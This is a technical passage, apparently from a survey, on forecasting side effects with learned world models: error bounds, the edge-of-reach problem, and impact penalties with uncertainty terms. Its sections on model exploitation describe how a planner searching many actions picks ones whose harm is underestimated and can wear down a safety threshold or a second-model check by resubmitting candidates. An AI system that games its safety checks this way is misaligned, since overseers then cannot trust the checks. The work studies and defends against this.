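As before, J(π) is the expected return of policy π in the real world. Let Ĵ(π) be its expected return in the learned model, with the same rewards. Let V(s) be the real expected return from state s onward under π. For one state and action, define

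G(s, a) = (average V(s′) if the model picks s′) − (average V(s′) if the real world picks s′)

The lemma is then

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σₜ γᵗ · E[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the states and actions are those on the path the model predicts.

To see why, imagine a run in which the model generates the first j transitions and the real world generates the rest, and call its expected return Wⱼ. Then W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the model's return as j grows. The runs behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ are alike for the first j transitions. They differ in who generates the next one, and the real world takes over after that, so

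Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ · E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

When these differences are added up, every intermediate W cancels and only Ĵ(π) − J(π) is left.

The lemma is useful because it concerns the predicted path, which the agent can calculate without acting. A designer can therefore check coverage at each predicted step and ignore model errors off that path. But nobody can calculate G exactly, because it depends on the real value V.

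G also weights each error by its effect on later return. If the reward depends only on deliveries, a model that wrongly predicts that the crate stays intact may have a G of zero. To apply the lemma to the crate, a designer can replace the delivery reward with one that equals 1 at every step the crate is intact. The lemma holds for that reward too, and Ĵ − J then measures the error in forecasting the harm.

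### How large an error the bound allows

Yu and colleagues replace G with a limit that doesn't require knowing V. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let D be the largest one-step error, measured by total variation distance as in MOReL's detector. Then G is at most D/(1 − γ) in size. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γD / (1 − γ)²

For a one-step error of 0.01, as in the MOReL example, the limit with γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 99, out of a greatest possible return of 100. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9, out of 10.

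Part of the first figure comes from a wasteful proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which, as in MOReL's proof, is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. When the rewards are known, this gives

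|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − D))

| Discount factor | Greatest possible return | Usual bound, D = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Nobody can improve on the second bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In a warehouse version of their example, a damaged rack has a 1% chance of collapsing at each step, and the model predicts that it will stand forever. With a reward of 1 for each step the rack stands, the model predicts a return of 100, but the real return is about 50. While the rack stands, the model's prediction for the next step has a 99% chance of being right, yet the rack has a 63% chance of collapsing within 100 steps.

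A forecast can be accurate even when its error bound is loose. To be wrong by 50, nearly all its errors must point the same way and never be corrected. This worst case is more realistic for side effects than for locomotion, because errors in forecasting a robot's walk often partly cancel, while errors from ignoring an irreversible collapse don't.

Like MOReL's, the bound shows how accurate each step must be. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point out of 100 at γ = 0.99, D must be about 0.0001. The requirement is less strict if the model is accurate on most of the predicted path. If the error is 0.01 on a tenth of the discount-weighted path and zero elsewhere, the usual bound falls from 99 to 9.9.

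Total variation also penalizes small errors heavily when objects move predictably. If the model puts the crate 1 mm from its true position and both predictions are certain, D is 1, the largest possible value. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the distance itself. It assumes that V changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, which they note is generally impossible to verify. The assumption also fits poorly at the end of a belt, where a few centimeters can determine whether a crate breaks.

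How fast a penalty's error can grow depends on how the penalty adds up effects. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that error in the return can grow with the square of the horizon, because errors accumulate in the state and every later reward depends on that state. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on error that grows only linearly with the number of steps. Its planner operates in a deterministic world and is scored only on whether it reaches the goal at the last step.

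An impact penalty that sums the differences between two futures over all later moments can accumulate more forecast error than one that compares them at a single moment. For example, with a one-step error of 0.01, the forecast probability that the crate is broken can be off by at most 18 percentage points at step 20 and 63 at step 100. The error in the forecast number of steps the crate spends broken can reach 2 after 20 steps and 37 after 100.

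### The edge-of-reach problem

Most offline methods avoid long rollouts by predicting only a few steps ahead from a logged state and using a learned value for everything after that. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a serious flaw in this approach by giving such methods a perfect model in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Sims and colleagues tested MOBILE, one of the best methods at the time, which lowers the reward wherever its models disagree. They replaced its learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. Each figure below is an average over three datasets. RAVL is the remedy they propose.

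| Simulated body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's score collapsed on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets, but barely changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. The result also applies to MOPO, MOReL and similar methods. Their penalties all measure uncertainty about the dynamics, so with the true dynamics every penalty is zero and the methods become identical.

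The cause lies in how the agent learns values. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. For every predicted transition from s to s′, training moves the estimate toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Each training update changes the value at s, using the value at the next state, s′, to compute the target. The last state of a k-step rollout appears only as s′. This is harmless if other rollouts pass through the same state at an earlier step. But there may be states that can be reached from the logged states in k steps but no fewer, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. Training uses their values in the targets for other states but never corrects them.

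Suppose the warehouse logs include crates up to 1 m along the belt, and rollouts last five steps. Within a rollout, the belt can carry a predicted crate to 1.5 m at most. A crate at 1.5 m appears only at the end of a rollout, so its value is whatever the network happens to output.

An error of size x in that value at the last step, k, adds γᵏ⁻ᵗx to the estimate at step t. In a five-step rollout with γ = 0.99, this is over 95% of x at every step. The policy also selects actions with high estimates, which leads it to the states with the largest overestimates. Those estimates raise the targets for other states, which can raise the estimates further.

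The usual explanation for such failures was that the policy finds places where the model predicts rewards that are too high. Sims and colleagues checked this by comparing the rewards in the model with the real ones:

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Real reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

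Without a penalty, the estimated values rose above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a true value of that size would need a reward of about 10⁸ at every step. The predicted rewards were below 10 and no higher than the real ones, so they can't explain the estimates.

A simpler experiment isolated the cause. An agent moved around a plane where each action was added to its position. It had the exact dynamics but trained on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, then declined as it began heading for states it had never trained on. By the end it ignored the reward and went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

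RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The networks' estimates tend to differ more where training hasn't corrected them, so their minimum is especially low at edge-of-reach states. In the plane experiment, the estimates did differ much more at those states. Ten networks were enough for every locomotion dataset except one, which needed 30.

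Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because models also tend to disagree far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are common. MOPO's penalty correlated only modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. The collapse under true dynamics is much stronger evidence than this correlation.

RAVL doesn't remove the need to deal with model error. Sims and colleagues say it suffices on these benchmarks because the learned models are already very accurate there, and that other environments may have both model error and the problem RAVL addresses. On tasks with images, they got better results by also keeping a penalty for model uncertainty. A warehouse model with no data on falling racks would need protection from both problems.

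### Untrained values in an impact penalty

AUP and relative reachability calculate impact penalties from differences between learned values, so untrained values could also corrupt those penalties. This is an inference, since Sims and colleagues tested only task performance.

Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the crate is intact. With γ = 0.99, a crate that stays intact has a value of 100 and a broken one has a value of 0, so the penalty for breaking it should be 100. If training never updated the value of either state, the network might output 73 and 71, for a penalty of 2, while a network with different starting weights might output 85 and 40, for a penalty of 45. The difference between two untrained values doesn't forecast the effect of breaking the crate, even if the world model predicted both states accurately.

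The error will probably make the penalty too small in some common cases. Networks often give similar outputs for similar inputs, and states with a broken and an intact crate may differ in only one variable. The reachability tables described earlier have a similar problem, because two unfamiliar states both look like dead ends and the difference between them is close to zero.

RAVL's remedy of taking the lowest estimate doesn't carry over directly. It makes the agent cautious about a single value, but the penalty is the difference between two states' values, and taking the lowest estimate for both may make that difference too small. A safer rule is to record which states' values training has updated, and to treat the penalty as unknown if either value comes from a region without updates. Disagreement between value networks can help find such regions, but it has the same weaknesses as disagreement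 between world models.

Even a perfectly trained value can miss a delayed harm. AUP's values assume that the agent will act to maximize each auxiliary reward. Five steps after the robot puts the crate on the belt, it could still take the crate off, so the value of keeping the crate intact remains high whether or not the robot will actually do so. A short rollout can detect the break only if the value at the end is calculated assuming that the robot does nothing or follows the policy it will really use.

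### Choosing a horizon

A forecast of H steps followed by a learned value has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴV(s_H)

A longer rollout relies more on the model and less on the value estimate at its end. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and a one-step model error of 0.001.

| Steps in the rollout | Weight on the value at the end | Limit on the chance that the model has diverged from reality |
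|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 39% |

The best rollout length depends on the model. *DRILL* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot tasks, its main method's score rose from 74.4 with 20-step rollouts to 83.4 with 100 steps, then fell to 78.6 with 200. The score of an older method, WMPO, fell steadily over the same range, from 67.4 to 49.8. WMPO's predicted images had the lower pixel error, so image accuracy would have been a misleading guide to how far ahead each model could usefully predict.

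*A fixed, short horizon* keeps model error small but misses any harm after the last step. Five steps are enough for a rack that starts to tip at once, but not for the crate on the belt. Adding a value estimate at the end of each rollout can account for later harm, but only if training covered the states where the rollouts end and the estimate is based on the right later behavior.

*A horizon set by uncertainty* ends the rollout when the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) runs rollouts of hundreds of steps this way. This is a drawback for side effects because the predictions are likely to differ just when something unfamiliar happens. The rollout may stop as the crate reaches the end of the belt, one step before the crate breaks. The result should then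 be "unknown after step 59", not a penalty of zero. If all the models wrongly predict that the belt goes on forever, the rollout continues and misses the break.

The rollouts for the action and for inaction may stop at different times. Comparing their final states would then mix the effect of the action with the effect of the extra time. The penalty should compare their states at the same step and record that one forecast ended before the other.

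*A long horizon with a learned value at the end* reaches the break on the belt and gives the final value much less weight. It can still miss harms that depend on a precise sequence of events, such as a crate clipping a rack, because the accumulated position error may exceed the gap between the crate and the rack. It also misses later harms that the value doesn't represent, such as damage to something no auxiliary reward involves.

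| Choice of horizon | Delayed harms it can miss |
|---|---|
| Fixed and short, no value at the end | Anything after the last step |
| Fixed and short, learned value at the end | Harm that follows an untrained state, or that the value assumes the agent will prevent |
| Stopped by uncertainty | Anything after the stop, and harm that all the models wrongly rule out |
| Long, learned value at the end | Harm hidden by accumulated error, and later harm that the value doesn't represent |

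It is sensible to choose the rollout length for a particular harm based on the harm's delay rather than on the model. The belt takes 60 steps to carry the crate to its end, and a 5% error in speed adds about four more, so the rollout should last at least 64 steps and preferably 70. The withheld-action test should run for the same length. If the model's forecasts are unreliable that far ahead, the action is unsupported for that harm, even if the forecasts for the first 20 steps are excellent.

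Some delays are too long for any rollout. If the robot loosens a bolt on a rack, the rack may stand for months before it falls. The forecast can still show a harmful change if the state includes the bolt's tightness, because that changes at the first step. Similarly, a variable for "crate on a belt with nobody at the end" would flag the robot's action 60 steps before the crate breaks. Somebody has to know in advance that a loose bolt or an unattended crate leads to harm, but the model no longer has to predict when the harm will happen.

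## What happens when a planner searches against the forecast

A planner compares the forecasts for many candidate actions and picks the action with the best forecast. It is therefore likely to pick an action whose forecast is too good, a problem researchers call *model exploitation*. The problem can arise even if the model's errors average to zero.

### Why the lowest forecast is too low

Suppose the warehouse robot considers many ways of pushing the rack, at different heights, angles and speeds, and all of them have a true impact of 4. The model's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the push with the lowest forecast impact.

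| Pushes considered | Average of the lowest forecast | Chance that some forecast is below 2 | Chance that some forecast is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 21% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | Nearly 100% | 74% |

The model's forecasts are unbiased over all the pushes, but they tend to underestimate the harm of the one the planner chooses. If a safety rule forbids any action with a forecast impact above 2, a search over 100 pushes will usually find one that passes. The last column matters if the robot can also take the other aisle, which has an impact of 1 that the model forecasts exactly. The planner nearly always takes the aisle when it considers 10 pushes, but usually pushes the rack when it considers 1,000.

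Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a general formula. If N candidates differ little in reality and their forecasts have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about

σ √(2 ln N)

For 100 candidates this gives 3.0, somewhat more than the exact 2.5. Because of the logarithm, the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it grows in direct proportion to the size of the errors. Jia and colleagues call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, an older name from decision analysis.

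Errors that all the candidate pushes share don't affect the choice between them, but they can still make every push look safer than the aisle. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 100 forecasts would average 2.7 instead of 1.5. Similar pushes probably share much of their error, so 1,000 of them may have the effect of far fewer independent ones.

Choosing the action with the lowest forecast impact also favors actions whose forecasts are least accurate. Suppose all 100 candidates still have a true impact of 4, but the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90 familiar actions and 1 for 10 untried ones. An untried action will then have the lowest forecast about 99% of the time. If a planner maximizes forecast reward minus a penalty for forecast impact, errors in both forecasts affect its choice, so it tends to pick actions whose benefits are overestimated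 and whose harm is underestimated.

### Early evidence from offline reinforcement learning

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with a planner that used a learned model without safeguards, giving both the same data from a partly trained policy. The unguarded planner's real return first rose to about the level of earlier methods that used no model. After a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, it fell quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. MOReL's real return kept rising almost steadily, and the return predicted by its pessimistic model never went far above it. To stop the unguarded planner at its peak, an engineer would have had to run its policies in the real environment.

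Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty for uncertainty. Each cell of the table lists MOPO's score first and MBPO's second, both averaged over six training runs.

| Source of the data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy (random) | 35.4 / 30.7 | 11.7 / 4.5 | 13.6 / 8.6 |
| Partly trained policy (medium) | 42.3 / 28.3 | 28.0 / 4.9 | 17.8 / 12.7 |
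| Policy during its training (mixed) | 53.1 / 47.3 | 67.5 / 49.8 | 39.0 / 22.2 |
| Fully trained policy and a weaker one (medium-expert) | 63.3 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 56.0 | 44.6 / 7.6 |

The penalty raised the score on 11 of the 12 datasets and increased the average from 23.5 to 36.7. The exception was the medium-expert Hopper data, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 38.0 for a mean score of 63.3 and 34.5 for the mean of 56.0. Imitating the logged actions scored 111.9 on the same Hopper data, so neither planner made good use of those actions.

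The penalty mattered most on a task that differed from the logged behavior. On the Ant's 30-degree task, MBPO's return was 14, less than 1% of MOPO's. On HalfCheetah's jumping task, MBPO's return was 2,971, about three-quarters of MOPO's.

These comparisons don't show how much of the damage came from wrong predictions, because truncated rollouts that end in untrained values can cause a similar collapse.

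### Searches against latent world models

Recent studies of *latent world models* mostly avoid that complication, because their planners don't use a learned value. A latent world model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image. The planner is given a goal image and searches for actions whose predicted final state is close to it, scoring each plan by the remaining distance. Researchers can then run the plan in a simulator, compute the same distance using the real final image, and attribute the difference to the model.

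Planners usually search with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). In a typical setup, CEM draws 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws 300 more from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this about 30 times.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) ran CEM's current plan in a simulator after every iteration. In its Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, though the predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 iterations. After 10 iterations, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans also appeared in their real costs. After 20, only 44% did, so the search was favoring plans mostly because of errors in the model.

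The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

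To measure how often a planner exploits its model, Tian and colleagues define the *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that the planner solves at some iteration but fails with its final plan. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

*Gradient-based planning*, another kind of search, calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then moves the actions in the direction that lowers it. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared it with CEM on 50 unseen trajectories in a maze. Gradient-based planning steadily reduced the predicted cost but not the real one, while CEM reduced both and left almost no gap between them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradients lead the search into states outside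 the training data, where the predicted cost has many false minima. Tian and colleagues also measured an adversarial rate of zero for CEM on a maze task with the same kind of model, although their Wall results show that the model can mislead CEM too.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) explains the gradient planner's behavior by splitting the predicted cost into two parts:

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

where ε is the model's optimism about action a. A planner can lower C_pred by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism, and the gradient pushes toward both. Over up to 90 gradient steps from 720 starting states, the predicted error kept falling while the average optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) likewise warns that a search keeps returning to action sequences where the model's error is favorable, even if such errors are rare in the training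 data.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* used a single gradient step to find misleading actions, for which the model's forecast matched a recorded outcome better than its forecast for the action that really caused that outcome. The experiment tried three step sizes on 10,000 recorded transitions in each of four environments, and ran 1,000 of the misleading actions in the simulator for every model, environment and step size. In the simulator, actions found with larger steps missed the recorded outcome by more. A tiny step will lower the forecast error of almost any imperfect model, so it is more worrying that many of the largest steps also lowered it in several settings.

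### When the search is at fault

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good action. To test for this, Jia and colleagues used the planner's cost function to score a solution already known to work. If that solution scores better than everything CEM tried, the failure came from the search; otherwise, it came from the model's scoring.

On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with one model. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model's scoring of plans caused all 67 failures. The Metaworld scores ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when they were calculated from real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to guessing, when they were calculated from predictions.

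Making the search four times larger raised the number of successes on the block task from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second Metaworld model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. *IMWM* (2026) also found that replacing the learned model with the real environment barely helped a planner with a limited search, and made it slightly worse on one task.

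### Proposing only actions near the data

One defense is to restrict the candidates the planner can consider. The simplest restriction, keeping each action within the range seen in training, reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On a cube-moving task, the rate stayed at 16% because the planner combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) restrict which whole action sequences the planner can consider. They train a network to turn random codes into short action sequences like those the data contain for the current state, and the planner searches over the codes. The model's error was several times larger on ordinary candidates than on the dataset, and using the codes made this increase smaller. Success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62% on average. For a four-legged robot in a maze, success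 on goals two cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to correct a robot arm when its usual policy stops making progress. The planner varies the policy's actions along patterns found in the logs. Replacing these patterns with generic smooth noise lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on four tasks. Over 3,000 simulated trials, the full system rescued 369 runs that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. On one task, the model wrongly predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues say that basing the variations on the logs reduces the planner's exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

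The restriction has to apply to the state and action together, because a wheel command from the logs is still an untried action when a rack is in the way. A strict restriction prevents the robot from considering an untried action that would be safer than all the familiar ones.

### Training on the planner's own proposals

Another defense is to collect the actions that the planner favors, find out what they really do, and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues did this with a simulator. They also tried *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. It changes recorded states and actions slightly, in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the recorded outcome. The table shows success rates.

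| Task | Gradient-based planning, original model | After training on its proposals | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the planner's proposals helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't close the gap, and that adversarial training works because it makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change. This could be a drawback for forecasting side effects, because adversarial training builds in a strong form of the smoothness assumption, which fails when objects touch.

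*Action-Consequence Alignment* instead adds a training penalty whenever slightly altered actions match the recorded outcomes better, on average, than the actions that caused them. Success rates rose by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The paper also ran the misleading actions in a simulator and trained on their outcomes, which improved planning more than training on the same number of random changes. If the warehouse robot ran the planner's top-ranked pushes outside a simulator, it would learn about the harm only by causing it.

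### Searching less

The selection example suggests that a planner may do better by considering fewer candidates. On Wall, stopping CEM early, at an iteration chosen on separate problems, raised success from 39% to 56%. Stopping early added only 4 percentage points on the cube task and nothing on a third task. Couso Coddou and colleagues found that on one navigation task, picking the best of a single round of candidates succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 69% for refining candidates repeatedly. However, a small search may miss the good action, as it did with the T-shaped block.

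In the extreme case, the planner doesn't use the model to choose actions at all. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues found the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end positions best matched the task. Carrying out the average of those sequences solved 127 tasks, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87. Most of the advantage over a model-based search came from placing the robot's hand correctly. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems, because the recorded paths go through the door at different times. A warehouse robot that averaged a left detour and a right detour around a rack might drive straight into it.

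### Checking the plan with a separate model

A second model can check the chosen plan if the planner hasn't searched against it. In the example with 100 pushes, the first model's lowest forecast averages 1.5. A second model with independent errors would forecast 4 on average for the same push, which is correct. If the two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second forecast averages

4 − 2.5ρ

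With a correlation of 0.8, it averages only 2, so the second model repeats most of the mistake. Two networks trained on the same logs may well be that similar. A model based on other robots' data or on measured physics would be a better check.

The check also loses value with repeated use. A push with a true impact of 4 has a 2.3% chance of getting a forecast below 2 from the second model. If the planner keeps submitting new pushes after each rejection, it is searching against the second model too, and the chance that at least one of 30 such pushes passes is 50%. A safer rule is to fall back on a familiar action after one or two rejections.

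Tian and colleagues put a *round-trip check* inside the search. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action between them, and the planner adds a penalty if this estimate differs from the planned action. With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. A penalty on disagreement between five models gave 61% success on Wall.

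Doubling the iterations lowered the checked planner's success on Wall from 76% to 65%, which suggests a long enough search can find weaknesses in the check too. The check can also hurt a planner that barely needs it. On the T-shaped block, it lowered one such planner's success from 67% to 52%.

A more basic limitation of the round-trip check is that it can miss side effects. If the model wrongly predicts that the rack will stay upright when the robot drives forward, the robot's predicted movement still matches its wheel command, so the plan can pass.

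### How exploitation shows itself

The clearest sign that a planner is exploiting the model is that the predicted result keeps improving with more search while the real result stays the same or gets worse. A single forecast seldom reveals this. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting unfamiliar predictions, and none reliably separated bad plans from plans that still worked. A score based on distance from the training data did no better than guessing. The planner had searched for a predicted future that ended at the goal, so the predicted endings of bad plans also looked realistic. Disagreement within an ensemble of models may also be less reliable here, since its correlation with error fell on policies that exploit the model.

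Frequent replanning can hide the problem. On Wall, CEM succeeded 88% of the time when it stopped each search after 10 iterations and could make a second plan from wherever the first one ended. But replanning can't undo some side effects, such as a robot knocking over a rack.

The withheld-action test should therefore include actions the planner chose as well as a random sample. Testers can let the planner search over 10, 100 and 1,000 pushes in a simulator, then compare the forecast and true impact of each push it selects. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test of a planner, though detecting a rare harm takes many more. If the forecast impact falls from 2.5 to 0.8 as the search grows and the true impact stays at 4, the planner is exploiting errors in the model. Testers should also compare the error on the selected pushes with the error on random ones,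 because a model can be unbiased on random pushes and still miss most of the harm in the selected ones.

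## Putting uncertainty into the impact penalty

A planner that favors actions with low forecast impact tends to pick ones whose impact the model underestimates. An agent can compensate by treating uncertain outcomes as worse than the model's average prediction, which researchers call *pessimism*. MOPO, one of the offline methods described earlier, does this for reward, and much of the reasoning behind it also applies to impact.

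### MOPO's penalized reward

MOPO trains its agent inside the learned model, but with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − β · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, β is the weight on that estimate, and λ is still the weight on impact.

The telescoping lemma explains why this helps. It expresses the gap between predicted and real return as a sum of one-step errors, γG(s, a), along the path the model predicts. If βu(s, a) is at least as large as the error at every step, the penalty removes at least as much reward as the model wrongly adds. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π, and J̃(π) its return in the model with the reduced reward. Then

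J̃(π) ≤ J(π)

for every policy, so a planner can't find one that looks better than it is.

Yu and colleagues use this to limit how much the agent loses by being cautious. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest J̃, and let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along the path the model predicts for π. Then for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2β · ε(π)

The proof has three steps. First, J(π̂) is at least J̃(π̂), by the inequality above. Second, J̃(π̂) is at least J̃(π), because π̂ is the best policy under the reduced reward. Third, J̃(π) is at most 2βε(π) below J(π), because the penalty subtracts βε(π) and the model's estimate of the return may be too low by up to another βε(π).

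π can be any policy, including the one that produced the logs. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and error is measured by total variation distance, then β is 99. If u averages 0.0005 along the logged policy's path, ε is 0.05, and MOPO's policy is at most 9.9 points worse than the logged policy, out of a possible 100. If nothing can be guaranteed about the model's prediction for the first step, u is 1 there and the penalty is 99 points. At that weight, the penalty is almost as strict as MOReL's HALT state.

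The guarantee holds only if u never underestimates the model's error for any state and action. Yu and colleagues had no estimate with this property, so their experiments used the ensemble's largest predicted variance, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees". The theory no longer determines β in that case, so they tuned it. A designer should raise β if u tends to underestimate the error and lower β if u tends to overestimate it.

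Yu and colleagues also compared several penalties while leaving the rest of MOPO unchanged. The table shows average returns.

| Task | Predicted variance (MOPO) | Disagreement between models | True model error | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed data | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 | 6,409 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 1,916 | 1,924 | Not available | 1,421 |
| HalfCheetah jumps while running | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 | −981 |
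| Ant runs at 30° | 2,531 | 2,256 | Not available | 19 |

On the jumping task, a penalty based on the true error, which only a simulator can supply, did no better than one based on the rough estimate. This is good evidence that a rough estimate can be enough for earning reward on mild extrapolations, but it doesn't show that the estimate would detect a rare side effect.

### Carrying the guarantee over to impact

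Researchers have seen the need to combine the two ideas. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that any powerful agent with an imperfect world model should discount the utility of actions whose outcomes are uncertain, so that it doesn't exploit the model's errors. *Low impact agency* defines an impact measure that uses the agent's own predictions, but leaves the case of an imperfect model to future work. No published method seems to combine an impact penalty with an estimate of model error, so the formula below is a new derivation and is untested.

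Let s_a be the true state after the action and s_∅ the true state after doing nothing, with ŝ_a and ŝ_∅ as the forecasts of these states. The true impact is I = d(s_a, s_∅), and the forecast impact is Î = d(ŝ_a, ŝ_∅). By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points, so

I ≤ d(s_a, ŝ_a) + d(ŝ_a, ŝ_∅) + d(ŝ_∅, s_∅)

The true impact is therefore at most the forecast impact, plus the error for the action, plus the error for inaction. If u(a) and u(∅) never underestimate those errors, the agent can safely use the penalized reward

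r − λ · [Î + u(a) + u(∅)]

Unreachability, relative reachability and AUP all satisfy this inequality. The order of the states matters for the two reachability measures, because getting from x to y may be easier than getting from y to x. For AUP, the error terms must cover mistakes in the learned auxiliary values as well as in the predicted states. This penalty still includes the forecast impact when the model is perfect, whereas MOPO's penalty falls to zero.

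The bound is loose when the two forecasts share an error, as with the earlier model that places every object 3 cm too far to the left. If a push moves the rack 30 cm, that model forecasts the displacement exactly, but the bound allows for 36 cm. For doing nothing, the bound allows for 6 cm, although the true impact is zero by definition.

A tighter version estimates the error in the impact directly. As in the withheld-action test, each model forecasts both futures, so shared errors can cancel. This gives one impact forecast Iᵢ per model. If u_I never underestimates the gap between I and Î, the bound becomes

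I ≤ Î + u_I

### Doubt about the state and doubt about the impact

Models can predict different next states but the same impact. When the robot carries a crate around a corner, for example, the models may predict different amounts of sway but no damage. Small differences in the predicted state can also mean large differences in impact. If a rack falls once it tilts past 15°, forecasts of 14.9° and 15.1° differ in whether it falls.

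*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) describes a similar difference between MOPO and MOBILE. MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the next state, while MOBILE samples ten possible next states, calculates the value of each, and penalizes the variance of those values. An impact penalty can work like MOBILE by applying the impact measure to each sampled outcome and penalizing the spread of the results.

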